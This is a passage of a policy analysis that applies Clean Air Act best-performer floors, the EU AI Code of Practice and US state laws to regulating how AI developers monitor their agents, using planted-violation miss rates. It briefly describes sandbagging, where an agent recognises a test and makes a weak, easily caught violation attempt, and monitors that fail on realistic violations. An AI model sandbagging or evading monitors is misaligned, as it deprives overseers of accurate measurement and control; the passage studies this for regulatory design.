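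The chapter applies these terms to different duties. Providers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate their models, to model how a risk might turn into actual harm, and to estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. The same level applies to elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do so that a test does not underestimate it. A provider's safety framework, the document that describes its whole approach, must also be state of the art. Safety mitigations and the monitoring of a model after its release only need to be appropriate.

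Recital (a) in the chapter's introduction narrows this difference. Under it, a measure will "often" have to match or exceed the state of the art to count as appropriate, except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk, which is a demanding test. A provider could perhaps meet it for the risk that a small model will help someone build a nuclear weapon, but it would be very hard to meet for loss of control over a highly capable agent. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, took the recital literally, nearly every important safety mitigation for a frontier model would have to be state of the art.

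Several parts of the text cast doubt on such a strict reading. The word "often" in the recital leaves room for exceptions beyond the one named there, and another recital calls for measures in proportion to the risk. The drafters also included "at least state-of-the-art" in only some duties, presumably on purpose. On the other hand, the chapter's rule on interpretation requires readers to construe every duty in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Most plausibly, a provider may use a less advanced mitigation but should have a good explanation ready.

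Recital (f) also gives providers some flexibility. If a provider can show equal or better safety through different and more efficient means, its approach should count as advancing the state of the art. This resembles the D.C. Circuit's view that results matter more than equipment, although here the focus on results helps a company defend an unusual method.

### Which duties cover oversight

The European Commission's Code has no separate category for oversight. The methods by which developers check and correct their systems fall under several duties, with different levels:

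| What the developer does | Type of duty in the Code | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a monitoring model that holds suspicious agent actions for human review | Safety mitigation | Appropriate |
| Has staff mark harmful answers and retrains the model on the marks | Safety mitigation | Appropriate |
| Watches a released model's use and hidden reasoning for signs of trouble | Post-market monitoring | Appropriate |
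| Tests whether a model tends to deceive people or can evade oversight | Model evaluation | At least state of the art |
| Plants violations to find out how many its monitor misses | Test of a mitigation's effectiveness | At least state-of-the-art techniques |

A developer therefore has to measure its oversight with leading techniques, but the oversight itself may be less advanced. If a developer uses an excellent test and finds that its monitor catches only two of every ten serious violations, it has met its testing duty. Whether the monitor is good enough depends on what "appropriate" means for that model and on how strictly the AI Office reads recital (a).

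This arrangement makes some sense because mitigations have to fit the model. A developer whose agents can only draft emails doesn't need the monitor another company built for agents with server access. Good measurement is useful for almost any model. It would also give a regulator much of the information needed to compute a floor later, provided that developers tested against the same violations, which the Code does not require.

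The testing duty has a gap, however, because how thoroughly a developer must test a mitigation depends on how much its safety case relies on that mitigation. A developer that argues its model would be harmless even without a monitor may test the monitor only lightly. If that argument is wrong, the developer will need the monitor but know little about how well it works.

Some of the riskiest agents are those a developer uses internally, such as agents that write the code for its next model. Post-market monitoring begins only when the developer places a model on the market, but safety mitigations apply throughout a model's life, including development. The glossary's definition of "use" also covers use by the developer itself. A monitor for internal agents therefore has to be appropriate too.

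### Who decides what the state of the art is

Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets out how to determine which measures are state of the art, how to settle disagreements or when to update the answer. In *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out this gap and propose a way to fill it, arguing that scholars, civil society and independent experts should have a say as well as providers. Their argument follows from the glossary, because if best practice is what providers accept and the state of the art goes beyond best practice, it would make little sense for providers' acceptance to determine the state of the art too.

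They propose three criteria:

- **Availability.** Providers must be technically able to adopt the measure. It can't be merely an aspiration.
- **Proportionality.** The measure must strike a good balance between effectiveness and burden.
- **Verifiability.** Independent experts must be able to check the claims made for it.

The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the same memo, describes how this might work. Anyone could submit evidence for a new measure to the AI Office through a secure channel. The AI Office would assess it, with help from a panel of scientists on contested claims, and announce any change. It would also keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures and restrict access to sensitive details.

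A register would remove much of the uncertainty in the verbal clause, because a developer could look up what the AI Office expects. It would also make the clause more like a fixed list of methods, which can become outdated. The memo's preferred forms of validation include peer review and independent reproduction, but developers revise their methods within months, and both forms of validation can take longer than that. Outside researchers may also lack the access to frontier models needed to reproduce a result.

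The proportionality criterion is also debatable because it brings cost into the definition of the state of the art, whereas Article 32 lists the two as separate considerations. The AI Office could then count cost twice, first when deciding that an expensive monitor is too burdensome to be state of the art, and again when deciding whether a developer's measures are appropriate. The Future Society tries to limit this effect by accepting more demanding measures where risks are high or uncertain, as they probably are in most frontier oversight.

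### Three test cases

A new method for monitoring agents might miss half as many serious violations as the usual ones. Whether the method matters legally depends on who uses it, who knows about it, and which legal test applies. The table gives the most likely answers. The last column assumes a floor based on measured miss rates.

| Situation | Best practice (EU Code) | State of the art (EU Code) | State of the art (data protection guidelines) | Computed floor |
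|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer uses the method and has published it | Not yet | Probably | Unclear | Counts |
| One developer uses the method and keeps it secret | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Counts if the regulator has the results |
| Academics have published the method and nobody uses it | Very unlikely | Possibly | No | Doesn't count |

**Used by one developer and published.** The Code's definition of best practice requires acceptance, and other providers could accept a method as the best before they adopt it. But one company's use of the method doesn't show that the others accept it.

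The method has a much better claim to be state of the art. It works on a frontier developer's real agents, and outsiders can read how it does so. The main doubt is whether it works on other developers' agents, which an independent replication could settle. The answer is less certain under the data protection guidelines, which refer to technology that exists in the market, because a tool that one company built for its own use may not be for sale.

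**A secret method used by only one developer** can't be best practice, because other providers cannot accept a method they have never heard of. It could literally be at the forefront of technology, and the definition of state of the art does not mention publication, but penalising a company for failing to adopt something it had no way to learn about would be unreasonable. The method would also struggle to meet the criteria of Eder and colleagues, since other providers couldn't adopt it and independent experts couldn't verify it. Eder and colleagues would allow partial disclosure where publishing the full method would make it less effective, for example by showing an attacker how to evade it.

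The developer that owns the secret method can still rely on it, because "appropriate" explicitly includes measures that exceed the state of the art. The developer must describe its safety mitigations to the AI Office in a confidential report, so the regulator may know about a better method that its rivals don't know about.

To compute a floor, by contrast, the regulator would need only the developer's miss rate, so the method could remain secret. If the developer misses 10 percent of violations and its rivals miss 20, the 10 percent counts toward the floor, and some companies may have to match it without knowing how. EPA's brick kiln rules had a similar effect on kilns that lacked access to clean clay.

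A technique that academics have published but nobody uses can still fall within the Code's definition of state of the art, which includes the forefront of research. The Future Society argues that anyone can advance the state of the art with sufficiently robust evidence. German law similarly allows a technique to be state of the art without confirmation in practice.

But an academic result may not transfer to a frontier developer's systems. Researchers might have tested the method on a small open model and a few thousand actions, while a developer's agents might take a million actions a day. If the method wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions, it would send about 10,000 false alarms a day to staff who can examine only a thousand. The AI Office could reasonably ask for a larger trial before expecting every provider to use the method.

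Under section 112, an unused method could not affect the floor, because no source has achieved anything with it. EPA could consider it only when deciding whether to go beyond the floor. A law that relied entirely on a computed floor would therefore exclude good academic ideas until some developer tried them.

### What US state laws require

Three US states have passed laws specifically on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three as very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audits. Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois modelled its law in significant part on the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto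 national standard, because developers release the same models across the country.

All three are mainly disclosure laws that require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In California, the framework must address "industry-consensus best practices", a standard close to Germany's generally accepted rules and the EU Code's best practice. But the developer only has to explain how it uses these practices, so it can apparently comply by describing a very limited use.

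California's law requires a developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model. The law does not define "adequate" and leaves that judgment to the developer. Once the developer has published a framework, however, it must follow it, and the state can seek penalties if it doesn't.

New York came closer to an adequacy requirement. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law into line with California's. The unreasonable-risk standard was vague, but it would have let the state challenge a developer just because its published framework was too weak.

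The Illinois law requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors confirm that companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). This should make it harder for a developer to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it, but it does not strengthen a weak framework.

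An audit of this kind can favour the developer with worse oversight. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that staff will review 100 agent actions a day. They do, but catch only 20 percent of serious violations. A competitor promises in its framework to catch 95 percent and catches 90 percent. The first developer complies and the competitor doesn't, although the competitor's oversight is far better. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both companies to promise procedures rather than results.

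None of the three laws would require a developer to adopt the improved monitoring method from the test cases. If the method became an industry-consensus practice, a developer in California would have to explain how it incorporates such practices into its framework. An EU provider, by contrast, may have to defend its mitigations as appropriate even if its framework describes them honestly.

### What is in force in December 2026

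The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them in the first year. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gave the start of enforcement as 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine the provider of a newer model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

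The Code is voluntary, so the fines are for violating the Act. A company that signed the Code but fell short of the state of the art would lose its easiest way to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the company had also violated the Act. A provider that never signed, such as Meta, has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin only on 1 January 2028. Until then, none of the three states requires developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their published frameworks.

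## Applying a best-performer floor to AI oversight

A regulator could try applying EPA's method to AI developers to set a numerical standard where the EU Code has only a qualitative one. The first step would be difficult because there are so few developers to compare.

### A pool of five to fifteen

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumes that about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow its rules. A group that small would fall under the Clean Air Act's best-five rule, so the floor would be the average performance of the best five providers, which make up between a third and all of the group.

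Expert grades allow a rough estimate of where this floor would fall. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded the general safety practices of nine companies on the US grade-point scale. The top five scores were 2.66 (Anthropic), 2.28 (OpenAI), 2.01 (Google DeepMind), 1.32 (Meta) and 0.88 (Z.ai, a Chinese company). Their average is 1.83, between a C minus and a C. If a US law covered only the five American companies in the index, xAI's failing 0.65 would replace Z.ai's score and the average would be 1.78. The top three companies would already pass in both cases.

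Without the best-five rule, the calculation would use only one or two companies. Twelve percent of 15 providers, rounded up as EPA does, is two, and twelve percent of eight is one.

### Comparing developers, models or deployments

Comparing models instead of companies would enlarge the pool without adding much independent evidence. The Code's drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the EU AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. With 50 models, the floor would come from the best six. But a developer with an excellent monitor may well use it on six of its own models, in which case one company would set the floor for everyone.

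A regulator could also compare deployments, meaning models used in particular settings, such as a coding agent with access to the company's servers. Oversight probably varies more between deployments than between models. A monitor that catches nearly every violation in code may do badly with an agent that browses the web.

Air law involves a similar choice. As the D.C. Circuit explained in 2016, a "major source" under section 112 can be a group of sources on one site under common control, while section 129 regulates each "distinct operating unit" of a facility that burns waste. The EU Code applies to providers of models, not of AI systems, but they should also consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it runs, because both can affect how well safeguards work.

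A company-wide average can hide a dangerous gap in oversight. Suppose a developer's chat agents take 90 percent of all actions and its server agents take the other 10 percent, with violations equally common in both. If oversight misses 2 percent of violations in chat and 40 percent on the servers, the average miss rate is only 5.8 percent. It therefore seems better to measure each type of deployment separately and hold the developer responsible for all of them. The drawback is an even smaller pool of developers to compare, since perhaps only four run comparable server agents.

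### When a model counts as new

Air pollution law gives existing sources of pollution up to three years to meet a less strict floor, but new sources must match the best performer immediately. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so under the same rules many existing models would be retired before the three years ran out. Nearly every important model would be new, so the best-performer limit would ordinarily apply.

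If the regulator instead compared developers, OpenAI and Google would remain existing sources indefinitely, and only start-ups would count as new. A start-up would have to match the best oversight in the industry from its first day, with less data and fewer staff than its competitors.

Updates also make a best-performer floor harder to apply. Under the sewage sludge rule that Sentelle reviewed in 2013, an old incinerator counted as new if its owner spent more than a set amount modifying it. EPA had planned to hold all new incinerators to limits based on the cleaner of two designs. It then gave the other design its own limits, partly because it did not want to discourage cities from modifying their plants. AI developers frequently modify models through further training and new tools. If a large update made a model count as new, a developer might split the update into several small ones, or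 delay an update that would have made the model safer.

Existing sources get looser limits because retrofits are harder than new designs, but that reason applies only partly to oversight. A developer can usually replace a monitor without retraining the model it watches, but if training has left a model's written reasoning hard to follow, no monitor added later will fully fix that. A simpler law might set one limit for all models, allow a few months to comply, and treat new models differently only where a developer has to act during training.

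### Six developers, worked through

In a hypothetical example, six developers take the same test, in which an examiner plants serious violations among each developer's agent actions. The miss rate is the share of planted violations that the developer's oversight fails to catch. The six miss rates are 2, 4, 5, 9, 10 and 30 percent.

The best five add up to 30, so their average, the floor, is 6 percent. Other rules give quite different results:

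| Rule | Highest miss rate allowed | Developers that must improve |
|---|---|---|
| Best single result | 2% | 5 of 6 |
| Second-best result | 4% | 4 of 6 |
| Average of the best five | 6% | 3 of 6 |
| Median of all six | 7% | 3 of 6 |
| Average of all six | 10% | 1 of 6 |
| Best five, with EPA's allowance for variability | about 15% | 1 of 6 |

A floor of 6 percent looks reasonable. It excludes the developer at 30 percent and would also require the two at 9 and 10 percent to improve.

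The floor is also sensitive to which developers are in the market. If the leader left, the best five would include the developer with a 30 percent miss rate, and the floor would nearly double to 11.6 percent even though no developer's oversight had changed. If a seventh developer entered with a miss rate of 3 percent, the floor would tighten to 4.6 percent.

The best single result depends even more on one company. In the 2024 boiler case, the D.C. Circuit noted that one limit for new boilers became 100 times stricter on the same data because EPA chose a different boiler as the best performer. The second-best result might be a decent compromise for a pool this small, since at least two developers have achieved it.

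So far the calculation treats each miss rate as exact. EPA would add a margin with its upper prediction limit. If the regulator has one result per developer and enters the five results as if they were five test runs, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 3.39. For five runs and 99 percent confidence, Parker and Shrager list a multiplier of 3.75. With three future runs in a compliance test (m = 3), the limit is:

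6 + 3.75 × 3.39 × √(1/5 + 1/3) ≈ 15.3

A limit of about 15 percent is looser than the 10 percent miss rate of the worst of the five. Only the developer that misses 30 percent would have to change anything, and the leader could let its miss rate grow sevenfold and still comply.

Parker and Shrager allow a lower confidence level for small datasets, which reduces the limit to 11.3 percent at 95 percent confidence and 9.8 percent at 90 percent. More testing helps only to a degree because, as NACAA objected, the formula also counts differences between performers. If each of the five developers took the test three times and repeated its own result exactly, the 15 runs would show no variation within any developer, but the limit would still be about 11 percent.

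An AI regulator could avoid this formula by planting more violations in each test, which would reduce much of the chance variation in the results and costs little compared with testing a smokestack again. If a test contains 1,000 independent violations, a developer with a true miss rate of 6 percent will miss no more than about 7.8 percent of them in 99 of 100 tests. With only 100 violations, the figure is about 12 percent. A large test would therefore need a margin of about two percentage points instead of nine.

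That margin covers only luck in the sample, not a change in what the agents do. In the sewage sludge case, a trade group pointed out that the sludge at one set of incinerators contained about twice as much lead in July 2009 as in January. Sentelle accepted that January tests might not represent how the plants perform in July. Similarly, a developer might do well on a test in March and then, in April, give its agents tools that the monitor has never encountered.

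### What a surrogate has to do

All of this assumes that the miss rate is worth measuring. People care about the harm done by real violations that oversight misses, and a test with planted violations measures that harm only indirectly.

In air law, such a stand-in is called a surrogate. The Clean Air Act doesn't mention surrogates, but the courts allow them under a demanding test. In a March 2018 decision about industrial boilers, the D.C. Circuit explained that reducing the surrogate must "invariably" and "indiscriminately" reduce the pollutant that matters. Courts had twice let EPA limit total dust in place of toxic metals. The dust always contains some metal, so a filter that removes more dust also removes more metal.

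The 2018 case (separate from the brick kiln ruling of the same year) concerned EPA's use of carbon monoxide as a surrogate for a group of organic pollutants, such as formaldehyde, that are hard to measure one by one. Incomplete burning leaves both carbon monoxide and organic pollutants in the exhaust, and more complete burning reduces both.

In 2011 the EPA computed carbon monoxide floors in the usual way. They ranged from 6 parts per million for one type of new coal boiler to 1,500 parts per million for one type of new biomass boiler. Companies objected to the strictest limits. In 2013 the EPA raised every limit below 130 parts per million to 130 parts per million, which weakened the standards for thirteen subcategories.

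EPA's reason came from its formaldehyde data. Formaldehyde fell with carbon monoxide until carbon monoxide reached about 150 parts per million, then appeared to rise as carbon monoxide fell further. EPA knew of no chemical explanation for this and concluded that the measurements were unreliable at such low levels. But it then cited the same measurements as evidence that cutting carbon monoxide below 130 parts per million would bring no further benefit.

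The court found this arbitrary because the data, if unreliable, could not show that the relationship stopped at 130. EPA also argued that burning was "essentially" complete at that level. The court answered that the Act has no "close enough" exception, so low emissions did not justify the limits if the best boilers could reduce them further. It sent the limits back to EPA but left them in force, as the Sierra Club had asked.

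Two years earlier, the D.C. Circuit had found another gap in the same rule. Even if carbon monoxide tracks organic pollutants perfectly, the best boilers might also remove those pollutants from the exhaust after burning. A limit on carbon monoxide alone would not account for this removal or require it of other boilers. EPA had to consider whether the surrogate captured everything the best performers did to reduce these pollutants.

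### Whether an oversight score would pass

Few, if any, of the scores available for AI oversight would meet the "invariably" test. The miss rate is the best candidate, and it helps to write out how it relates to harm:

undetected violations = actions × violation rate × real miss rate

A lower real miss rate guarantees fewer undetected violations when the first two terms stay the same, but those terms differ between developers. One developer's agents might commit 10 serious violations per million actions, of which its monitor misses 10 percent, or one. A rival's agents might commit 100, of which a better monitor misses 4 percent, or four. The rival has the lower miss rate but four times as many undetected violations per million actions.

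The first developer resembles a boiler with extra controls that the surrogate does not measure. It may have trained its agents better or given them fewer permissions. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made a related complaint, that "detection is not prevention", about the industry's reliance on inspecting models' internal workings and reasoning. A regulator could also measure the violation rate, but only from detected violations, so a developer with poor monitoring would appear to have well-behaved agents.

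The measured miss rate may also differ from the real one, because models may recognise tests. To test the monitor, an examiner can ask an agent to attempt a violation secretly. If the agent recognises the test, it may make a half-hearted attempt that is easy to catch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of concealment, known as sandbagging, among the reasons managing AI risk differs from managing risk in older industries. The monitoring model can cause a similar error if it notices that a planted violation looks staged.

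Suppose nine in ten planted violations look staged, and the monitor misses 2 percent of those and 30 percent of the realistic ones. Its measured miss rate is then 4.8 percent. If the developer improves the monitor until it catches every staged violation, the measured rate falls to 3 percent, but the monitor still misses 30 percent of real violations. The "invariably" test is supposed to rule out this kind of improvement.

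Easier work can also produce a low miss rate, and air pollution law is a poor guide for handling this. Under that law, a brick kiln with clean clay counts as a top performer even though its owner did nothing to reduce emissions. That makes some sense for mercury, because the kiln does emit less. Similarly, a developer whose agents only draft emails may cause little harm. But if the examiner gave that developer an easier test than the others, its score would not measure harm. In practice, the examiner would have to adapt the planted violations to each company's tools, and it would be hard to keep the difficulty equal.

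The carbon monoxide problem recurs when miss rates are very low. A developer that misses none of 300 planted violations could still have a true miss rate of about 1 percent. Under the reasoning of the 2018 ruling, a regulator could not use the test's imprecision alone to justify a rule that nobody has to go below, say, 3 percent. It would need evidence that lower miss rates bring no benefit.

EPA has a more modest method for levels too low for its instruments to measure. In the sewage sludge rule, as Sentelle describes it, EPA multiplied the lowest level its equipment could reliably detect by three and used the result as the limit whenever the computed floor was lower. This sets a limit the test can enforce without implying that lower levels aren't worth achieving. It also gives the regulator a reason to build a more sensitive test.

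A legislature could omit the word "invariably" and accept a surrogate that usually tracks the harm, provided that the examiner keeps the planted violations secret, models them on real incidents and replaces them often. Under a looser test, developers might work to raise the score rather than reduce the harm.

### What can be compared in 2025 and 2026

None of the main public comparisons of AI developers reports a common miss rate. With most major releases, developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Each developer chooses its own tests, so a figure in one developer's card rarely has a counterpart in another's.

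Anthropic and OpenAI came closer to a common test in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models. Those tests measured how the models behaved, not whether either company's monitoring would have caught bad behaviour. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), safety benchmarks have expanded, but work on responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment. A benchmark that scores a model's answers also doesn't measure whether a developer's monitoring would catch bad behaviour.

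Independent indices compare companies on one scale. The Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. One indicator, internal monitoring and control, is close to oversight in the sense used here. It is one of four indicators on existential safety, a group in which the highest grade was a D+ and six companies failed. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the published grades are averages of their judgments.

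These grades would make a poor surrogate. A company earns credit on one indicator for publishing the instructions it gives its models, and on another for taking part in the institute's own survey. Both may be good, but neither reliably stops a violation. A company could raise its overall grade while its monitoring stayed the same or got worse.

Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They gave a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, so outsiders can check the work. But they scored only what companies promise in writing, so a company could improve its score by editing the document. They note that practice may differ,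 and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

A regulator could use these studies to see which companies lead and which practices exist, but it would have to require a common test before it could compute a floor for oversight.

### Prescribing procedures when measurement fails

The Clean Air Act has a fallback for cases like this, which the D.C. Circuit called a "statutory Plan B". Under section 112(h), if a numerical limit is not feasible, EPA may set a work practice standard, which prescribes procedures or equipment. One reason a limit may not be feasible is that measuring emissions from that class of sources "is not practicable due to technological or economic limitations". The standard must still be consistent with what the best performers achieve.

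EPA needed it for boilers that are starting up or shutting down. Its test methods assume steady operation, and conditions inside the boiler change too much during those hours. The first version, in 2011, told operators little more than to follow the manufacturer's instructions. By 2015 the rule was much more specific:

- Operators must start the boiler on clean fuels.
- They must switch on dust controls within an hour of first burning anything else, and other controls "as expeditiously as possible".
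- Startup ends, and the numerical limits apply, four hours after the boiler first supplies useful heat.
- Each operator must write a startup and shutdown plan and record conditions such as temperature and pressure.

EPA calculated the four hours from the best performers. It had very little data on industrial boilers, so it looked at similar boilers in power plants, which report hourly. The best 12 percent of those became stable after four hours. The Sierra Club objected that some industrial boilers could stabilize sooner. The court accepted EPA's estimate, in part because the required records would let EPA tighten the rule later.

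The Sierra Club also argued that "as expeditiously as possible" was an empty phrase. In 2008 the court had struck down a rule that only required plants to operate in a manner consistent with good pollution control practice. The court upheld the 2015 rule because the phrase applied to specific devices and because regulators could check an operator's excuses against its records. A duty to take "appropriate" measures, as in the EU Code, looks rather like the rule struck down in 2008 unless something more specific accompanies it.

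The case for starting with work practices is strong in AI oversight. A regulator could require a monitor to read every action of any agent that can change the developer's code or servers, and require the most suspicious actions to be held for human review. It could base some of the details on what leading developers do. For example, if the five fastest developers review held actions within 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6 hours, the limit could be their average, 3 hours.

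The regulator would also have to say what happens when the monitor breaks down. According to the D.C. Circuit, EPA's boiler rule had special procedures for startup and shutdown but none for malfunctions, because nobody can plan for them. Boilers had to keep meeting the ordinary limits during malfunctions. AI developers have an easier option, since they can pause their agents until the monitor works again.

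The rules for smaller boilers are another useful model. EPA required regular tune-ups, rather than numerical limits, for the smallest units at major sources and for those that burn natural gas. It also required many owners to commission a one-time energy-saving study, at an estimated cost of $2,500 to $55,000, but did not require them to follow the recommendations. A law could likewise require smaller AI developers to pay for an outside review of their oversight.

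A developer could follow all of these work practices and still miss most serious violations because its monitor is bad. Judging developers by their practices would repeat EPA's mistake of judging plants by their equipment, which the courts stopped it from doing when it computes floors.

The most valuable procedure to prescribe may therefore be the test, with every developer required to let an examiner plant the same kinds of violations every few months and to report the results. The regulator would then have comparable miss rates within a year or two, and could replace some of the other procedures with a limit on the miss rate. The statute should specify who decides when measurement has become practicable. Otherwise developers, who may prefer the procedures they already follow, will have an incentive to argue that it has not.

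### Combining the best of everyone

Once a regulator measures more than one thing, it has to decide whether to take the best result on each measure or to pick the best developers overall. Suppose three developers have these results:

| Developer | Serious violations missed | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Time until human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 8 hours |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 4 hours |
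| C | 9% | 1% | 1 hour |
| Best on each measure | 2% | 0.1% | 1 hour |

No developer matches the last row, and A, B and C could fairly object that nobody has shown that one could.

Boiler companies made the same complaint in 2016. EPA had set a separate floor for each pollutant, and for two types of boiler no unit met all the resulting limits. Only two of 28 small, remote incinerators met all the limits for existing units, and none met all the limits for new ones. The companies said the Act required EPA to find the best real unit rather than invent a "hypothetical composite".

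The D.C. Circuit sided with EPA. The Act does not say how to decide which units are best, and the judges saw serious problems with an overall ranking. If EPA added up each unit's emissions, the top-ranked unit might emit very little of most pollutants but a great deal of one, making the limit for that pollutant needlessly lax. If EPA gave more weight to the most dangerous pollutants, it would have to rank risks, which Congress had tried to avoid at this stage. The limits were not unlawful merely because few or no units met all of them.

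An overall ranking of AI developers would have similar problems. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic has the highest overall grade, but OpenAI leads on risk assessment. Which company is "best" depends on how much weight each category gets, and each reviewer chooses those weights.

However, the ruling depended on the pollution controls being compatible. The companies had not named any that could not work together, and EPA had found no technical obstacle to combining them. The court discussed a senator's 1990 remark about incompatible technologies, where one is better for dust and the other for carbon monoxide. The senator expected EPA to choose the one that was better for health and the environment as a whole.

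Incompatible measures are common in AI oversight. Each developer chooses how suspicious an action must look before its monitor holds it. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more harmless actions. If each developer's agents take a million actions a day, developer A's staff face about 30,000 false alarms and developer B's about 1,000. Their monitors may be equally good and differ only in threshold. A rule that required both A's miss rate and B's false alarm rate might be impossible to meet with any existing monitor.

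It is better to hold one of the two constant. The examiner could let each developer flag the same number of actions, say 1,000 per million, and compare how many planted violations each one catches. A would have to raise its threshold for the test, and its miss rate would probably be much worse than 2 percent. Review time can remain a separate measure, because hiring more reviewers shortens it without making the monitor worse.

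Written commitments conflict with each other far less often. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a composite company, one that adopted the best commitment among its peers on every criterion, would score 54 percent, while the best real company scores 34 percent. The composite exceeds the median company most on governance (75 percent against 20) and least on risk analysis (39 percent against 17). A company can usually appoint a risk officer, as one competitor has, and also bring in internal auditors, as another has. For measures like these, the composite fairly represents what one company could do.

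A new law should explicitly authorise measure-by-measure floors, with an exception for measures that conflict, because this part of the 2016 ruling also rested on deference to EPA.

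## How the benchmark tightens or loosens over time

A floor computed from one year's test results reflects the leading developers of that year, so a law meant to keep up with them needs a way to change the floor. The regulator could recompute it on a schedule, with no discretion over the result. The regulator could instead review the floor every few years and change it only when it sees good reason. Or the legislature could set the floor once and change it only by passing another law.

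A fixed level is the easiest for companies to plan around, but in AI it would soon be out of date. Automatic recalculation tightens the benchmark even when the best performers do not improve, although it seems the natural choice for a rule meant to track them.

### When the floor recalculates itself

In the six-developer example, the floor is a miss rate of 6 percent. Suppose the three developers with higher miss rates improve until they just comply, and the other three change nothing. The regulator then repeats the calculation.

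| Situation | Miss rates (%) | Average of the best five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, 4, 5, 9, 10, 30 | 6 |
| Everyone meets 6 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 4.6 |
| Everyone meets 4.6 | 2, 4, 4.6, 4.6, 4.6, 4.6 | 3.96 |
| Everyone meets 3.96 | 2, 3.96, 3.96, 3.96, 3.96, 3.96 | 3.57 |

From then on, the best five are the leader and four developers at the old floor *F*, so the new floor is (2 + 4*F*)/5. The distance between the floor and the leader's 2 percent shrinks by a fifth each time, and the tenth floor is about 2.4 percent. The floor falls even though nobody has invented anything, because each round of compliance improves the results that go into the next average.

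If the goal is 2 percent, which one developer has shown is possible, the law could simply require it by a certain date. The recalculating floor instead gets there through many small steps, so a developer that has just built a monitor to meet 4.6 percent may have to replace it a year later to meet 3.96 percent.

The later steps may also cost more and achieve less. Suppose a developer's yearly oversight bill is $60 million divided by its miss rate in percent. Cutting the miss rate from 6 to 4.6 percent then adds about $3 million a year, while cutting it from 2.5 to 2 percent adds $6 million for a reduction of only half a point. A floor that ignores cost, as the Clean Air Act's does, can require that last half point even if it isn't worth the money.

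The benchmark both helps and hurts the leader. If everyone else does only the minimum, the floor never drops below 2 percent, so the leader does not have to improve, and its rivals' costs rise towards its own. But it no longer stands out as safer than they are. And if it improves to 1 percent, the whole industry, including its own future models, starts moving towards 1 percent, which gives the leader a reason not to disclose a better method.

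Companies rarely aim for exactly the legal limit, though. If every developer can keep one percentage point of headroom and does so, the successive floors are 6, 4.2, 2.96 and 1.96 percent. A leader that has stayed at 2 percent would be breaking the law under the fourth floor.

The allowance for variability is a technical choice about statistics, but it can keep the benchmark from tightening. EPA's formula turned the 6 percent average into a limit of about 15 percent. Only the developer at 30 percent has to improve. The best five stay as they were, so the next calculation gives 15 percent again.

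Automatic recalculation can also loosen the standard. If a new generation of agents is harder to monitor and every miss rate doubles, the floor doubles to 12 percent, even though the public would probably want more protection then.

### Why US air law does not work this way

Section 112(d)(6) of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its standards at least once every eight years and "revise as necessary" in light of "developments" in how plants control pollution. The provision for this "technology review" does not mention floors, but environmental groups have argued for years that EPA must compute a new floor whenever it revises a standard.

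The D.C. Circuit's *National Association for Surface Finishing v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015) gives the fullest account of the dispute. The case concerned more than a thousand plants that release a mist that can cause cancer when they put chromium finishes on products from plumbing fixtures to airplane wings. EPA set limits in 1995 and tightened them in 2012 without computing new floors.

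The environmental groups argued from the Act's text that a revised standard is a new standard, and that every standard EPA issues must be at least as strict as the floor. A floor set from current data would be based only on what the best plants had achieved after years under the old limits, without regard to cost. The judges accepted that this floor would presumably be stricter than the old one, and probably stricter than anything EPA would choose after weighing cost.

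EPA distinguished between issuing a standard for the first time, which requires a floor, and revising it "as necessary", which calls for judgment. The D.C. Circuit sided with EPA, but mainly because earlier rulings bound it. In 2008 the court had rejected the claim in a case where EPA had reviewed a standard and left it unchanged. In 2013 it applied that ruling to a case where EPA had changed the standard, though it called the argument now "far better developed". The groups complained that no panel had ever properly addressed their reading of the text.

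In the 2015 ruling, the court held that EPA does not have to recompute floors. It left open whether EPA could choose to, noting in a footnote that no case had decided this.

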